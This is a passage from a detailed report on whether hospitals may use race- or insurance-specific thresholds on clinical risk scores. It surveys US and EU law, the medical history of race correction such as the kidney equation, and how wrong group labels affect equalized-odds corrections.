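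These experiments concern how many people are selected from each group, and Lipton and colleagues say their results do not carry over directly to equal opportunity. A court may also forbid a rule even if it is efficient. But the work undermines the assumption that a model is legally safe because race is not among its inputs.

### Title VI and the retreat from disparate impact

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination based on race, color or national origin in any program that receives federal money. This covers nearly every American hospital through Medicare and Medicaid. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court treated it as beyond dispute that the statute itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. One department's rule in the Federal Register (2026) quotes this passage to support the recent changes.

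For decades, federal departments went further than the statute by issuing Title VI regulations that also barred practices with discriminatory effects. After *Sandoval*, patients could not sue under those regulations, but a department could still investigate a hospital and put its funding at risk.

The federal government has largely abandoned that power. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made eliminating disparate-impact liability wherever possible federal policy. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations in December, and the Department of Education has also rescinded its provisions. On July 23, 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced the same change for the programmes it funds, with immediate effect.

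*HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, by LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people, lists the deleted provisions. One had barred running a programme in ways that had discriminatory effects. Another had let a hospital give "special consideration" to race to reach groups it was not serving adequately. This second provision was the closest the regulations came to permitting race-specific thresholds, and a hospital can no longer cite it.

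HHS will still consider statistical disparities, alongside other evidence, in deciding whether discrimination was intentional. Audit results therefore keep some legal weight, and a hospital that had known about a large racial gap for years and done nothing would find its inaction hard to explain. But Paula Stannard, the director of the department's civil-rights office, said that HHS would not press hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". An official with that outlook would probably see race-specific thresholds as an example of such sorting, even though the statistic here counts sick patients whom the hospital missed.

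The National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, objected to the Justice Department's rule because it expects the rule to make discriminatory effects in health care harder to identify, prevent and remedy. A hospital now faces less federal legal risk than in 2024 if it leaves a racial gap in place, and more if it uses race-specific thresholds to close the gap.

### The federal rule on decision tools

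Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age and disability. In 2024, HHS issued a rule under it that includes a section on "patient care decision support tools", 45 CFR 92.210. The term covers any tool a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, from paper flowcharts to machine-learning models.

Under the section, a hospital must not discriminate through such a tool. It must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to mitigate the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies. The duties to identify tools and mitigate risk took effect in May 2025.

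Most of the 2024 rule is still in force. A federal court in Mississippi struck down its gender-identity provisions in October 2025, and HHS confirmed in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections for race, age, disability and the remaining aspects of sex. The government's online text of its regulations, the eCFR, still listed § 92.210 in mid-July 2026. According to LeadingAge, the changes later that month were limited to Title VI.

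HHS explained the duties in an open letter, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025). The letter supports auditing, since it lists checking a tool's real-world performance and monitoring it for discrimination among the ways to mitigate risk. It also suggests testing whether a tool's output varies with race. It does not prescribe a particular remedy or discuss separate thresholds.

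The letter's main example is an older equation for kidney function that gave different results depending on whether the clinician entered "Black" or "non-Black". The equation led to fewer specialist referrals and transplant listings for Black patients. HHS told hospitals still using it to make sure that patients entered as Black did not lose services they would have qualified for as non-Black. Hospitals could also follow this instruction by switching to an equation that doesn't use race.

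A race-specific threshold fits poorly with that reasoning. The duties in the second and third parts of § 92.210 apply to a vendor's readmission model if its inputs measure any of the six listed characteristics, so a model that uses age or sex is covered even if it omits race. Once the hospital adds a threshold by race, its decision tool also uses race, and the duties apply to that correction. A white patient who narrowly misses a call can then make the complaint that HHS described in the kidney example, because the patient would have received the call if a different race had been recorded. HHS also wrote that it may consider whether a hospital had adapted or customised a tool, and that race is "more suspect" than age, which more often has a clinical purpose.

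The letter is dated ten days before the administration changed in January 2025, so it is a weak guide to how HHS would now treat a hospital that used race to help a disadvantaged group.

Courts have also not settled whether anyone can still bring a complaint about racial impact under Section 1557. The statute borrows its protected grounds from Title VI and three other laws. In *Doe v. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee* (2019) and *Doe v. CVS Pharmacy* (2020), two federal appeals courts held that the statute does not create a separate standard for health care. That reasoning would limit race claims to intentional discrimination, but both cases were about disability.

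### Equal protection after the Harvard case

The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds public hospitals directly. The Supreme Court applies the same standard, through Title VI, to private institutions that take federal money. If a hospital classifies patients by race, the classification must pass strict scrutiny, whichever race benefits. The hospital must show that it has a compelling interest and that its use of race is narrowly tailored to that interest.

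*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) shows how demanding the test has become. The Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The majority found that the universities' goals were too vague to measure, that race counted against some applicants because places were limited, and that the programmes relied on stereotypes and had no end point.

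A hospital's thresholds would do better than Harvard's programme on some of these points, because their goal is numerical and the hospital could drop the rule once a better score arrived. They would do worse on others, because the rule would apply race mechanically to every patient, much like the automatic 20 points for minority applicants that the Court rejected in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003). Patients would also be competing for calls if the nurse had time for only 490. In the earlier calculation, equal true positive rates meant that she reached 15 fewer of the returning commercially insured patients.

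The majority in Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard named very few interests that the Court had accepted as compelling. One is remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. No court has decided whether equal miss rates in medical care could be another. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Thomas, would read Title VI as a flat ban on using race, so a hospital could not justify its rule at all.

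A court would probably consider why the gap exists. A lower threshold for Black patients is much easier to defend if it corrects a score that understates their risk than if it equalises error rates on an accurate score. Even when correcting the score, the hospital would have to explain why better inputs or another race-neutral fix would not work. Courts have not yet ruled on either use.

A dispute over scarce COVID-19 drugs brought the courts closest to ruling on whether treatment decisions may use race. In December 2021, New York's health department advised clinicians to count non-white race or Hispanic ethnicity as a risk factor when deciding who should get the drugs. Two residents sued, and the courts dismissed their case because they had not shown that the guidance injured them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Roberts v. McDonald*, in June 2023. Justices Alito and Thomas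 added that if a government rationed treatment by race again, the case would deserve prompt review.

Using one threshold for all patients is legally safer, even if the hospital considers the effect on racial groups when choosing it. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), a federal appeals court upheld new admissions rules at a selective Virginia school. Officials had wanted a more diverse intake, but the rules did not consider applicants' race. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2024. By the same reasoning, a hospital could lower its threshold for all patients partly because the old one missed so many Black patients.

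The Justice Department takes a harder line on motive in its July 2025 guidance to recipients of federal money, which treats neutral criteria as unlawful when an institution picks them as proxies for race. A uniform threshold is a less obvious target than, for example, a preference for certain postcodes, but a hospital would be wise to record its medical reason for choosing one.

### The ban on separate cut-offs in employment tests

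The nearest analogy to group-specific thresholds is in employment law. In the 1980s, the US Employment Service, which referred job-seekers to employers, reported aptitude scores as percentiles within the applicant's own racial group, so the same raw score gave Black and white applicants different percentiles. Congress ended the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids employers to "use different cutoff scores" for employment tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

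The 1991 ban would apply to the invented hospital when it hires nurses, but not when a nurse decides which patients to phone, because it does not govern how hospitals treat patients. Lawyers could still argue from it in either direction. Congress has never passed an equivalent for medicine, which suggests that the ban leaves open whether hospitals may use separate cut-offs by race. But a judge might take it as a sign of how American law regards such cut-offs, whatever their purpose.

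Employment law also bears on training with group data. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven had discriminated against firefighters who did well on a promotion exam when it threw out the results because too few minority candidates would have been promoted. The Court left employers free to consider racial effects while designing a test. Lipton and colleagues see group-blind training as a good fit with that distinction, because the developer considers race only before anyone has a score. A developer who calculates new thresholds for future patients also does so before they have scores, but the resulting rule uses race in each decision.

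### What legal scholars disagree about

The main scholarly arguments about race in algorithms predate the Harvard decision, which affects how well they hold up.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Deborah Hellman treats a difference between groups in the balance of false positives and false negatives as a reason to suspect unfairness, but not as unfairness in itself. She argues that the law restricts the use of race in algorithms less than many designers assume. Her argument for using race is most persuasive where it makes predictions more accurate, for instance because the same measurement predicts different things in different groups. That argument supports recalibration within groups more strongly than thresholds that override accurate risks to reach parity.

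In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Pauline Kim argues that not every use of race is affirmative action that needs a special defence. Building a model involves many choices, and she says a designer can consider race in some of them without discriminating against anyone. Only the strategies that do discriminate would have to meet the heavy burden of justification. Her argument easily covers auditing and better data collection, but it is much harder to apply to a separate threshold for each race, because that changes individual decisions on the basis of race.

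Jason Bent is more willing to defend the practice as affirmative action. In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), he argues that voluntary versions should be lawful even under the 1991 ban on adjusting test scores, and that at least some government uses should pass strict scrutiny as remedies for past discrimination.

Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang were more pessimistic in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020). They considered most technical fairness methods incompatible with the university admissions cases, which barred fixed numerical weights for race. They thought public contracting law was more promising, because courts there had allowed numerical remedies tied to an institution's own past discrimination. A hospital following that approach would have to estimate how much of today's gap its own conduct had caused, which it cannot tell from its error rates.

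The Harvard decision strengthened Ho and Xiang's warning and made Bent's constitutional argument harder to win. Kim's argument is less affected, at least for the first three acts, because those acts don't use race in the decision about each patient.

### When insurance type defines the groups

Neither Title VI nor Section 1557 protects insurance type as such, and § 92.210 does not include it among the inputs that hospitals must look for. Under the Constitution, a public hospital would ordinarily need only a rational reason to treat patients differently by insurance type, because the Supreme Court held in *Harris v. McRae* (1980) that poverty alone does not trigger strict scrutiny. A lower readmission threshold for Medicaid patients is therefore far easier to defend under federal law than a lower threshold for Black patients.

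However, insurance type can be a proxy for a protected characteristic. HHS describes Medicare as covering people who are 65 or older or have a disability, and Medicaid as covering people who have low incomes, have a disability or are pregnant. If a hospital raised its threshold for Medicare patients, most of those who no longer got a call would be old or disabled, and some could complain under Section 1557.

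Claims of age or disability discrimination might fail. Section 1557 relies on the Age Discrimination Act for age, and that Act allows distinctions that reasonably take age into account as a factor necessary to a programme's normal operation. Disability claims based only on a policy's effects are uncertain. In *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), the Supreme Court assumed that disability law applies to some unintended effects. But it let Tennessee cut the hospital days that Medicaid would cover each year from 20 to 14, even though disabled patients were more likely to need longer stays.

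Whether insurance type is an unlawful proxy for race depends mainly on why the hospital chose it. Under *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a neutral rule counts as intentional discrimination if officials adopted it because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of that effect. The hypothetical hospital has a good reason for its choice, since its records show that the score understates Medicaid patients' risk. A hospital that first planned thresholds by race, then switched to insurance type when its lawyers objected, would find its choice hard to defend.

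The Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act of 1986 (EMTALA) requires Medicare-participating hospitals with emergency departments to screen anyone who comes in asking for care. They may not delay the screening or any necessary stabilising treatment to ask how the patient will pay. Registration staff can ask about insurance if doing so causes no delay, so the ban on delay alone would not stop software from reading insurance type from an existing record.

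The duty to screen is a bigger obstacle, because courts have generally read it as requiring a hospital to give patients with similar symptoms the same screening. If an emergency department ordered a test at a risk of 5% for Medicaid patients and 10% for commercially insured patients, a commercially insured patient with a 7% risk could argue that the hospital had broken that duty. No court has decided how the duty applies to thresholds on a risk score. The phone call after discharge does not raise this problem, because the emergency has ended by then.

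State law can be stricter. New York's regulations entitle hospital patients to treatment without discrimination as to "source of payment". This protects commercially insured patients as well as Medicaid patients, so a lower threshold for either group could draw a complaint. A public hospital system in New York has tested thresholds by race and insurance. California bars insurance status from affecting emergency care.

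Some older hospitals are also bound by regulations under the Hill-Burton Act of 1946 because they accepted federal construction money. These regulations forbid them to discriminate on any ground unrelated to a patient's need for a service or the service's availability. A hospital could defend a lower threshold for Medicaid patients by arguing that it reflects need more closely than a shared threshold, because it corrects for understated risk. That defence would be much weaker if the score were accurate and the hospital only wanted to match error rates.

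Medicaid's rules require providers in its managed-care networks to offer Medicaid members opening hours at least as long as those they offer commercial patients. This is something like parity, but only in access to appointments, and it does not settle who should get a nurse's call.

### European rules on data for correcting bias

European law restricts which personal data a decision rule can use. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing "special categories" of personal data, including data on racial or ethnic origin and health, unless an exception applies. Age, sex and insurance type are not on the list, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can fall under Article 9 if they indirectly reveal information that is on it. An insurance record showing that someone qualifies for coverage through disability would probably count.

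Hospitals can process health data under an exception for diagnosis and treatment, which might also cover ethnicity where a doctor needs it to assess a patient. A hospital would find it harder to argue that matching two groups' error rates is necessary to treat an individual patient. Patients can give explicit consent, but van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, notes that organisations often cannot obtain valid consent. He knew of no national law that provided an alternative.

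Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, created a separate exception that let providers of high-risk AI systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias. Providers are the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their own name. The exception did not cover "deployers", such as a hospital that only uses a vendor's model.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed that from July 27, 2026, by replacing Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers and AI systems that are not high-risk. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be necessary. Legislators restored the older, tougher requirement that it be strictly necessary.

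Article 4a permits hospitals to use sensitive data to correct bias but does not oblige them to. A hospital may use this exception only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must pseudonymise the sensitive data, restrict and document access, and record why it needed them. It may not give other parties access to the data, which on its face rules out sending patients' ethnicity to a vendor for scoring. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

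Auditing fits these conditions well. A hospital could use ethnicity data to compare error rates and calculate possible thresholds, then delete the data. Applying the thresholds fits them less well, because the software would need every new patient's ethnicity for as long as the rule was in use.

Van Bekkum read the old exception narrowly, arguing that it covered bias in the datasets used to develop a system, but not bias in the model or bias that arises when someone uses the system in a new setting. For providers of high-risk systems, the new article keeps the cross-reference he relied on. The paragraph on deployers omits it, and according to the regulation's preamble, deployers' own actions can cause bias. A hospital could therefore argue that "correction" includes applying a corrected threshold, since nothing changes for patients until then.

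Article 4a is better read as covering testing and setting the rule but not routine use at decision time, because the duty to delete the data implies that the correction ends. Routine use would also have to be strictly necessary, which is hard to show when retraining the model or changing the threshold for everyone might reduce the bias without using any new patient's ethnicity. No court has interpreted the new article on this point, so a hospital that wants thresholds by ethnicity would need a separate basis under the GDPR for using ethnicity in each decision.

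The audit data could not simply be reused. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) considers the comparable case of an employer that collects ethnicity data to correct bias in recruitment. Correcting the bias can reasonably comply with EU law, but using the data for other purposes would break both the AI Act and the GDPR.

Changing a vendor's thresholds may also alter the hospital's legal role. Under the AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties, including examining the data for bias. Before setting its own thresholds, a hospital should ask whether the vendor's approved design allows for them.

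A lawful basis for processing ethnicity data does not by itself make it lawful to treat patients differently because of their ethnicity. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 forbids direct discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in health care, and a good purpose is not a general defence. The directive does let member states adopt measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnicity. The Court of Justice has not decided whether a hospital could rely on that provision to justify ethnicity-specific thresholds without a supporting national law.

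## Medical and data objections to race and insurance type as inputs

Even where the law lets a hospital set thresholds by group, staff have to find out each patient's group, and doctors have to accept that the group is relevant to care. Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an opinion article by an internal medicine doctor, describes software that required an answer to "Black, White, or other?" before calculating a patient's risk of heart disease, so the doctor had to ask the patient or guess.

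### Race as a stand-in for biology

Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, object that race is a poor proxy for biology, because genetic differences may be greater within a racial group than between groups. Diet, poverty or poor access to care can also make average measurements differ between groups, and a formula with a race term then treats these effects as natural features of the body.

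Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, trace race correction to the spirometer, a 19th-century device that measures lung capacity. Samuel Cartwright, a plantation physician, found that lung function was about 20% lower in Black Americans than in white Americans and presented this as evidence that Black people were suited to slavery. In 1974, a study of asbestos workers reported a 13% difference without properly accounting for social and environmental conditions. A modified version of its correction went into spirometers worldwide, so a Black patient needed worse lung function than a white patient to get the same diagnosis.

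A race term can also take the place of a better predictor. One calculator helped doctors judge whether a woman could safely attempt a vaginal birth after a caesarean. Black and Hispanic women had half the odds of a favourable recommendation. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues report that chronic high blood pressure explained the difference in risk. The revised calculator uses history of high blood pressure instead of race.

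### The kidney equation

Doctors usually use the blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. This estimate is called the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), and a higher value means healthier kidneys. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, recount that the first widely used equation, published in 1999, included race on the grounds that Black people had more muscle on average. That equation raised the estimate for Black patients by 21%. A later equation raised it by 16%, and one that added a second blood marker, cystatin C, raised it by 8%.

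In the United States, patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their eGFR falls to 20. Suppose two patients both have an estimate of 18 before any adjustment for race. The patient recorded as non-Black qualifies, but the adjustment multiplies the estimate of the patient recorded as Black by 1.16, which raises it to 20.9. That patient has to wait until the unadjusted estimate falls to 17.2 (20/1.16).

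In 2021, a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new equation for estimating kidney function that researchers had refitted without race. The national transplant network banned race-based estimates from July 2022. From January 2023, it also required transplant programmes to find Black candidates whom the old equations had delayed and to apply for backdated waiting time for them. UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* describes this policy, which uses race to identify the people harmed.

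In a study of 181,314 transplant candidates summarised by HealthDay (2026), 21,119 had gained waiting time by June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years. When the policy began, transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, while the rate for other candidates did not change significantly. Both rates then declined slowly in parallel. This comparison makes a general rise in transplants a less likely explanation for the increase.

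Missing records limited the remedy. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues found 274 Black candidates who might qualify. Of these, 109 gained an average of 2.7 years, but another 104 had no laboratory results on file to show they qualified.

These figures measure the effect of restoring waiting time, not the new equation's accuracy. Removing race can shift error from one group to another. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* reports that a race-free equation using both blood markers, age and sex was less biased in Black participants but overestimated kidney function in non-Black participants.

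### A race term and a threshold by race

Applying the 16% adjustment with a single cut-off of 20 produces the same decisions as using the unadjusted estimate with a cut-off of 17.2 for Black patients and 20 for everyone else. So a race term and a race-specific threshold can have identical effects, but they need different justifications. The adjustment implies that Black patients have healthier kidneys than other patients with the same creatinine, which doctors can test by measuring filtration directly. A threshold chosen for parity reflects the hospital's decision about which errors to accept in each group, not a claim about kidney function.

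The objection that race is a crude category applies to both race inputs and race-specific thresholds, because each treats everyone in a group alike. The risk of mistaking race for biology is greater with a race input, although a doctor who sees two thresholds without an explanation might also assume a biological reason. The objection that a race input can delay care applies fully to any group given a higher threshold. A lower threshold for Black patients would avoid that delay for them, but it could expose more of them to unnecessary treatment.

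People can reject race as a biological input and still support parity. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues recommend equalized odds to make algorithms perform consistently across groups. They also favour a "race-aware" approach, by which they mean using race to account for racism and social conditions.

The economist Charles Manski defends race as a predictor in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021). He argues that a predictor needs only a statistical association with the disease, so race can be useful even if it is a social category and does not cause the disease. If doctors knew a patient's DNA and environment, race might add nothing to the estimate. He accepts that some patients find the use of race offensive, but thinks they may still agree to it if the health benefit is large enough. Like Deborah Hellman's legal argument, his defence applies only where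 race improves the risk estimate, and does not extend to setting separate thresholds on a score that is already accurate.

### When leaving race out misjudges risk

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues give an example of how ignoring race can cause harm in *Designing equitable algorithms* (2023). They used a national health survey of about 18,000 American adults to estimate the risk of type 2 diabetes from age and body mass index (BMI). Screening is worthwhile when the risk is above about 1.5%.

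The race-blind model estimates a diabetes risk of 1.15% for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5, but close to 2% of Asian patients with that score have diabetes. It estimates a risk of 1.9% for a 40-year-old white patient with a BMI of 20.5, but the actual figure is 1.3%. A clinic using the model would screen the white patient and not the Asian patient, even though the Asian patient has the higher risk. Overall, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a worthwhile test, and about 9% of white patients would have one they did not need.

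Adding race largely corrects the estimates but leaves the error rates unequal. Among patients with diabetes, screening at a 1.5% threshold misses 1.7% of white patients and less than 0.1% of Asian patients. To bring both rates to 0.7%, a clinic would have to lower the threshold to 0.9% for white patients and raise it to 2.5% for Asian patients. Equalizing the rates would set a stricter standard for the higher-risk minority group, as the kidney equation did.

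*Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) provides values for expressing this in dollars. It counts a screening test as a cost of 1 and a detected case as a benefit of 70, with each unit worth $100. Under the parity thresholds, an Asian patient at 2% risk would miss a test with an expected gain of 0.02 × 70 − 1 = 0.4, or $40, while a white patient at 1% risk would have a test with an expected loss of $30.

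The same study found that adding race to the model brings surprisingly small benefits:

| Group | Same screening decision with or without race | Average gain per person from including race |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | $7.77 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 |
| Hispanic | 96% | $0.05 |
| Black | 97% | $0.04 |

A better estimate does not change the decision for most patients, because they are far from the threshold. Patients whose decision does change are close to it, so they gain or lose little, as with UTICalc. Coots and colleagues conclude that a clinic might reasonably leave race out if including it would damage trust. Their calculation assumes that finding diabetes is worth the same in every group. If its value differs between groups, the benefit of including race could be larger.

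Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, found a similar pattern for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. At least 95% of people would get the same decision whether or not the model used race. For heart disease, including race added a net benefit of 2.0 per 10,000 people, compared with 388 per 10,000 from using the race-blind model instead of treating nobody. They assumed that the models with race were accurate, and produced the race-blind versions by averaging over race instead of training new models.

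Including race in a risk model matters more when care is scarce. If only the riskiest quarter of people could have statins, a model that includes race would add about 80 per 10,000 for Black patients. Rationing denies treatment to people who would clearly benefit, so ranking them wrongly is more damaging. An inaccurate race term also does more harm when care is rationed, as it did for kidney transplants.

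Removing race as an input can help patients in one decision and harm them in another. Horsfall and colleagues report estimates that race-neutral lung equations would shorten the wait for a lung transplant by 4.3 days for Black and Asian candidates, because the equations would rate their lung function as worse. But when researchers gave American surgeons hypothetical cases, the same change cut referrals of Black patients for lung cancer surgery from 79% to 53%.

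### Insurance type changes with a patient's life

The medical meaning of insurance type is unclear, though doctors are unlikely to mistake it for biology. Patients qualify for Medicaid for different reasons, and their coverage can also affect which clinics will see them. Horsfall and colleagues warn that insurance status can act as a proxy for race in a model that omits race. But insurance status is not a good substitute for race. When Coots and colleagues added it to their race-blind diabetes model, along with income, family history and several other factors, the model's risk estimates still had errors that varied by race.

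Coverage can also change within a year, such as when someone starts a new job or misses a renewal deadline. Suppose the invented hospital's equal-opportunity thresholds are 0.20 for commercial patients and 0.12 for Medicaid patients. A woman on Medicaid goes home in March with a score of 0.16, and the nurse phones her. In May she starts a job with commercial insurance. When she goes home from a second stay in June with the same score, the nurse doesn't phone her because the score is below the commercial threshold.

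Whether a patient who switches from Medicaid to other insurance should keep the lower threshold depends on why the score understates Medicaid patients' risk. If years of poor access to care left diagnoses out of her record, those diagnoses are still missing after the switch, and she still needs the lower threshold. If the extra risk came from clinics that would not accept Medicaid, her new insurance may have reduced it. The hospital cannot use its records of scores, insurance types and outcomes to distinguish these explanations unless staff also follow patients who switch.

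The hospital could use the Medicaid threshold for anyone who had Medicaid at any time in the previous 12 months. This would prevent many abrupt changes in threshold, but staff would need each patient's coverage history. They would also have to recalculate the thresholds for this new group, because rates calculated from current coverage apply to a different set of patients.

Some patients arrive with unknown coverage, and the hospital may not establish that they qualify for Medicaid until after they leave. Their records then list Medicaid, although the nurse saw "unknown" on the day of discharge. The hospital should set its thresholds using the information available at discharge, and it needs a rule for patients whose coverage is unknown. The lower threshold is a sensible default if the intervention is a phone call, but the choice is harder if it is an invasive test.

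Insurance can also determine whether the hospital learns that a patient was readmitted. If the hospital tracks readmissions through insurers' claims, it can miss the return of a patient who loses coverage after discharge. If most of the missed returns are among unflagged patients, the measured true positive rate for Medicaid patients will be too high, and the hospital will correct too little. Records that omit returns to other hospitals can cause the same error.

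### What wrong labels do to equalised rates

Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, worked out when the method still helps if some group labels are wrong. They considered two groups and a yes/no flag. In their setting, the labels contain errors when the hospital calculates the rule, but are correct when it applies the rule to new patients. They require two conditions:

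- Among patients with the same true group and the same outcome, errors in the label are unrelated to the flag.
- For each outcome, the share of wrong labels in one group plus the share in the other is at most 1, and neither share is 1.

If both conditions hold, the corrected rule's gaps in true positive rates and false positive rates are each no larger than the original gaps. If there was an original gap and the two shares add up to less than 1, the gap shrinks. It approaches zero as the labels become accurate. Awasthi and colleagues also proved that the guarantee can fail if either condition does not hold.

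The guarantee that the gap will not grow is much weaker than a guarantee of equality. Suppose a random 20% of the insurance labels in each of the invented hospital's groups are wrong. The patients labelled commercial then include 80 real commercial patients who return, 64 of them flagged, and 40 Medicaid patients who return, 22 of them flagged. Their apparent true positive rate is 86/120, or 0.72. The apparent Medicaid rate is 104/180, or 0.58. The apparent gap is therefore 14 percentage points, while the real gap is 25.

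The best equalized-odds rule that uses only the flags, fitted to these mislabeled records, leaves Medicaid decisions unchanged. The nurse phones about 80% of flagged commercial patients and 1% of unflagged ones. When she applies the rule with correct labels, the true positive rates are 0.64 and 0.55, which leaves a 9-point gap. The weighted error total is about 900, between the original 850 and the 930 expected under full parity. Awasthi and colleagues usually saw the same pattern in their experiments, where wrong labels made the correction milder, so accuracy fell less.

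If 20% of labels are also wrong when the nurse makes her decisions, the rates become about 0.68 and 0.53, a gap of 15 points. The Medicaid rate is then lower than it was before the correction, because some flagged Medicaid patients are mislabeled as commercial and miss calls under the rule for commercial patients.

A hospital can easily break the condition that errors in the group labels are unrelated to the model's predictions. If software infers race from a patient's surname and address, and the risk model also uses the address, errors in the inferred race may be related to the flag. Insurance labels might likewise be wrong most often for people with few previous visits, who also tend to have low scores. In one of Awasthi and colleagues' tests, on census income data, errors related to the predictions sharply increased the gap even at moderate error rates.

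They also tested gender labels that a model predicted from personality scores, using a survey of 1,885 people about drug use. The predictions were wrong 40% of the time. For amphetamine use, the correction reduced the gap in true positive rates from 0.085 to 0.076 and the gap in false positive rates from 0.106 to 0.065. For cannabis use, the gap in false positive rates grew from 0.052 to 0.073, an increase they attributed to the limited sample.

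Wang and Singh (2025), in *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty*, tested the harder case, in which the group labels are also inferred when the method makes decisions. They compared six methods on COMPAS, credit card records and the Twitter posts of 736 politicians. They measured fairness by the ratio of the two groups' rates of favourable decisions, which is closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds.

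On the politicians' data, the ratio was 0.52 without correction. Group-specific thresholds raised it to 0.94 with true gender, but only to 0.70 or 0.71 with gender inferred by software at a balanced accuracy of 72% to 77%. Thresholds were one of the two methods most sensitive to wrong labels. Wang and Singh recommend using inferred labels only when they are at least 75% accurate, and using methods that depend less on the label when accuracy is near that level. Their recommendation is a weak basis for a clinical rule because they tested no patient data and did not measure how many sick people each group's threshold would miss.

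### Patients with several groups or none

The old kidney equation had no clear category for a patient with one Black parent and one white parent. If that patient's unadjusted estimate was 19, they would qualify for transplant waiting time if a clerk recorded "non-Black", but recording "Black" would raise the estimate to 22, too high to qualify. Race-specific thresholds would create the same problem. A hospital could let patients choose their category, add a multiracial group or apply the most favourable threshold among a patient's groups. Each option changes who is in which group, so staff would have to recalculate the error rates.

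Patients also belong to several kinds of group at once. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, applied equalized-odds thresholds to US census data and checked the results for combinations of race and sex. In 94.2% of the cases where the thresholds narrowed a gap by race or by sex, they also widened a gap between the combined groups or reduced accuracy for the worst-served combined group.

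Much of that figure is noise, because retraining an uncorrected model with a different random seed triggered the same warning in 55.0% of cases. Among corrections that lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, the figure was 61.7%, which Tomar could not distinguish from the 55.0%. Across all the corrections, accuracy fell by 13.3 points for both the whole population and the worst-served combined group. The main harm was therefore a general loss of accuracy rather than damage to one hidden subgroup.

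Tomar also hid some of the labels, which changed the recommended fairness method in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels changed it more often, in 53.8%. This is only partly reassuring for hospitals, because Tomar still used complete labels to choose and evaluate the methods, which a hospital with missing labels cannot do.

### Rules that need no label at the bedside

*Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) describes the need for a group label at decision time as a serious practical weakness of Hardt and colleagues' method. *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (2024) proposes training a second model that produces a corrected decision from the original score and the patient's other data, so the nurse would not need to know the patient's race or insurance type.

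The hospital would still need group labels to train the second model and check the results. It would also need each patient's detailed data at discharge, whereas the original method needs only the score and the group. The correction can target the right patients only to the extent that their other data reveal their group. Lipton and colleagues identified the same weakness in group-blind training.

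Suppose the hospital uses the lower threshold for everyone in low-income postcodes, where 70% of its Medicaid patients and 20% of its commercial patients live. If postcode is otherwise unrelated to the score, the Medicaid true positive rate rises to 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.55, or 0.725. The commercial rate stays at 0.80 or rises, so a gap of at least 7.5 percentage points remains. The nurse also makes extra calls to commercial patients whose risk the score may not understate, while Medicaid patients in richer areas still face the higher threshold.

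Where possible, it is better to find out what the race or insurance label stands for, as was done with high blood pressure in the childbirth calculator. If gaps in coverage explain the Medicaid patients' understated risk, the number of uninsured months in the past year could become an input. That number would still be relevant for the woman who changed insurance in May. But only the vendor can retrain the model to use it.

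## Setting thresholds for small groups

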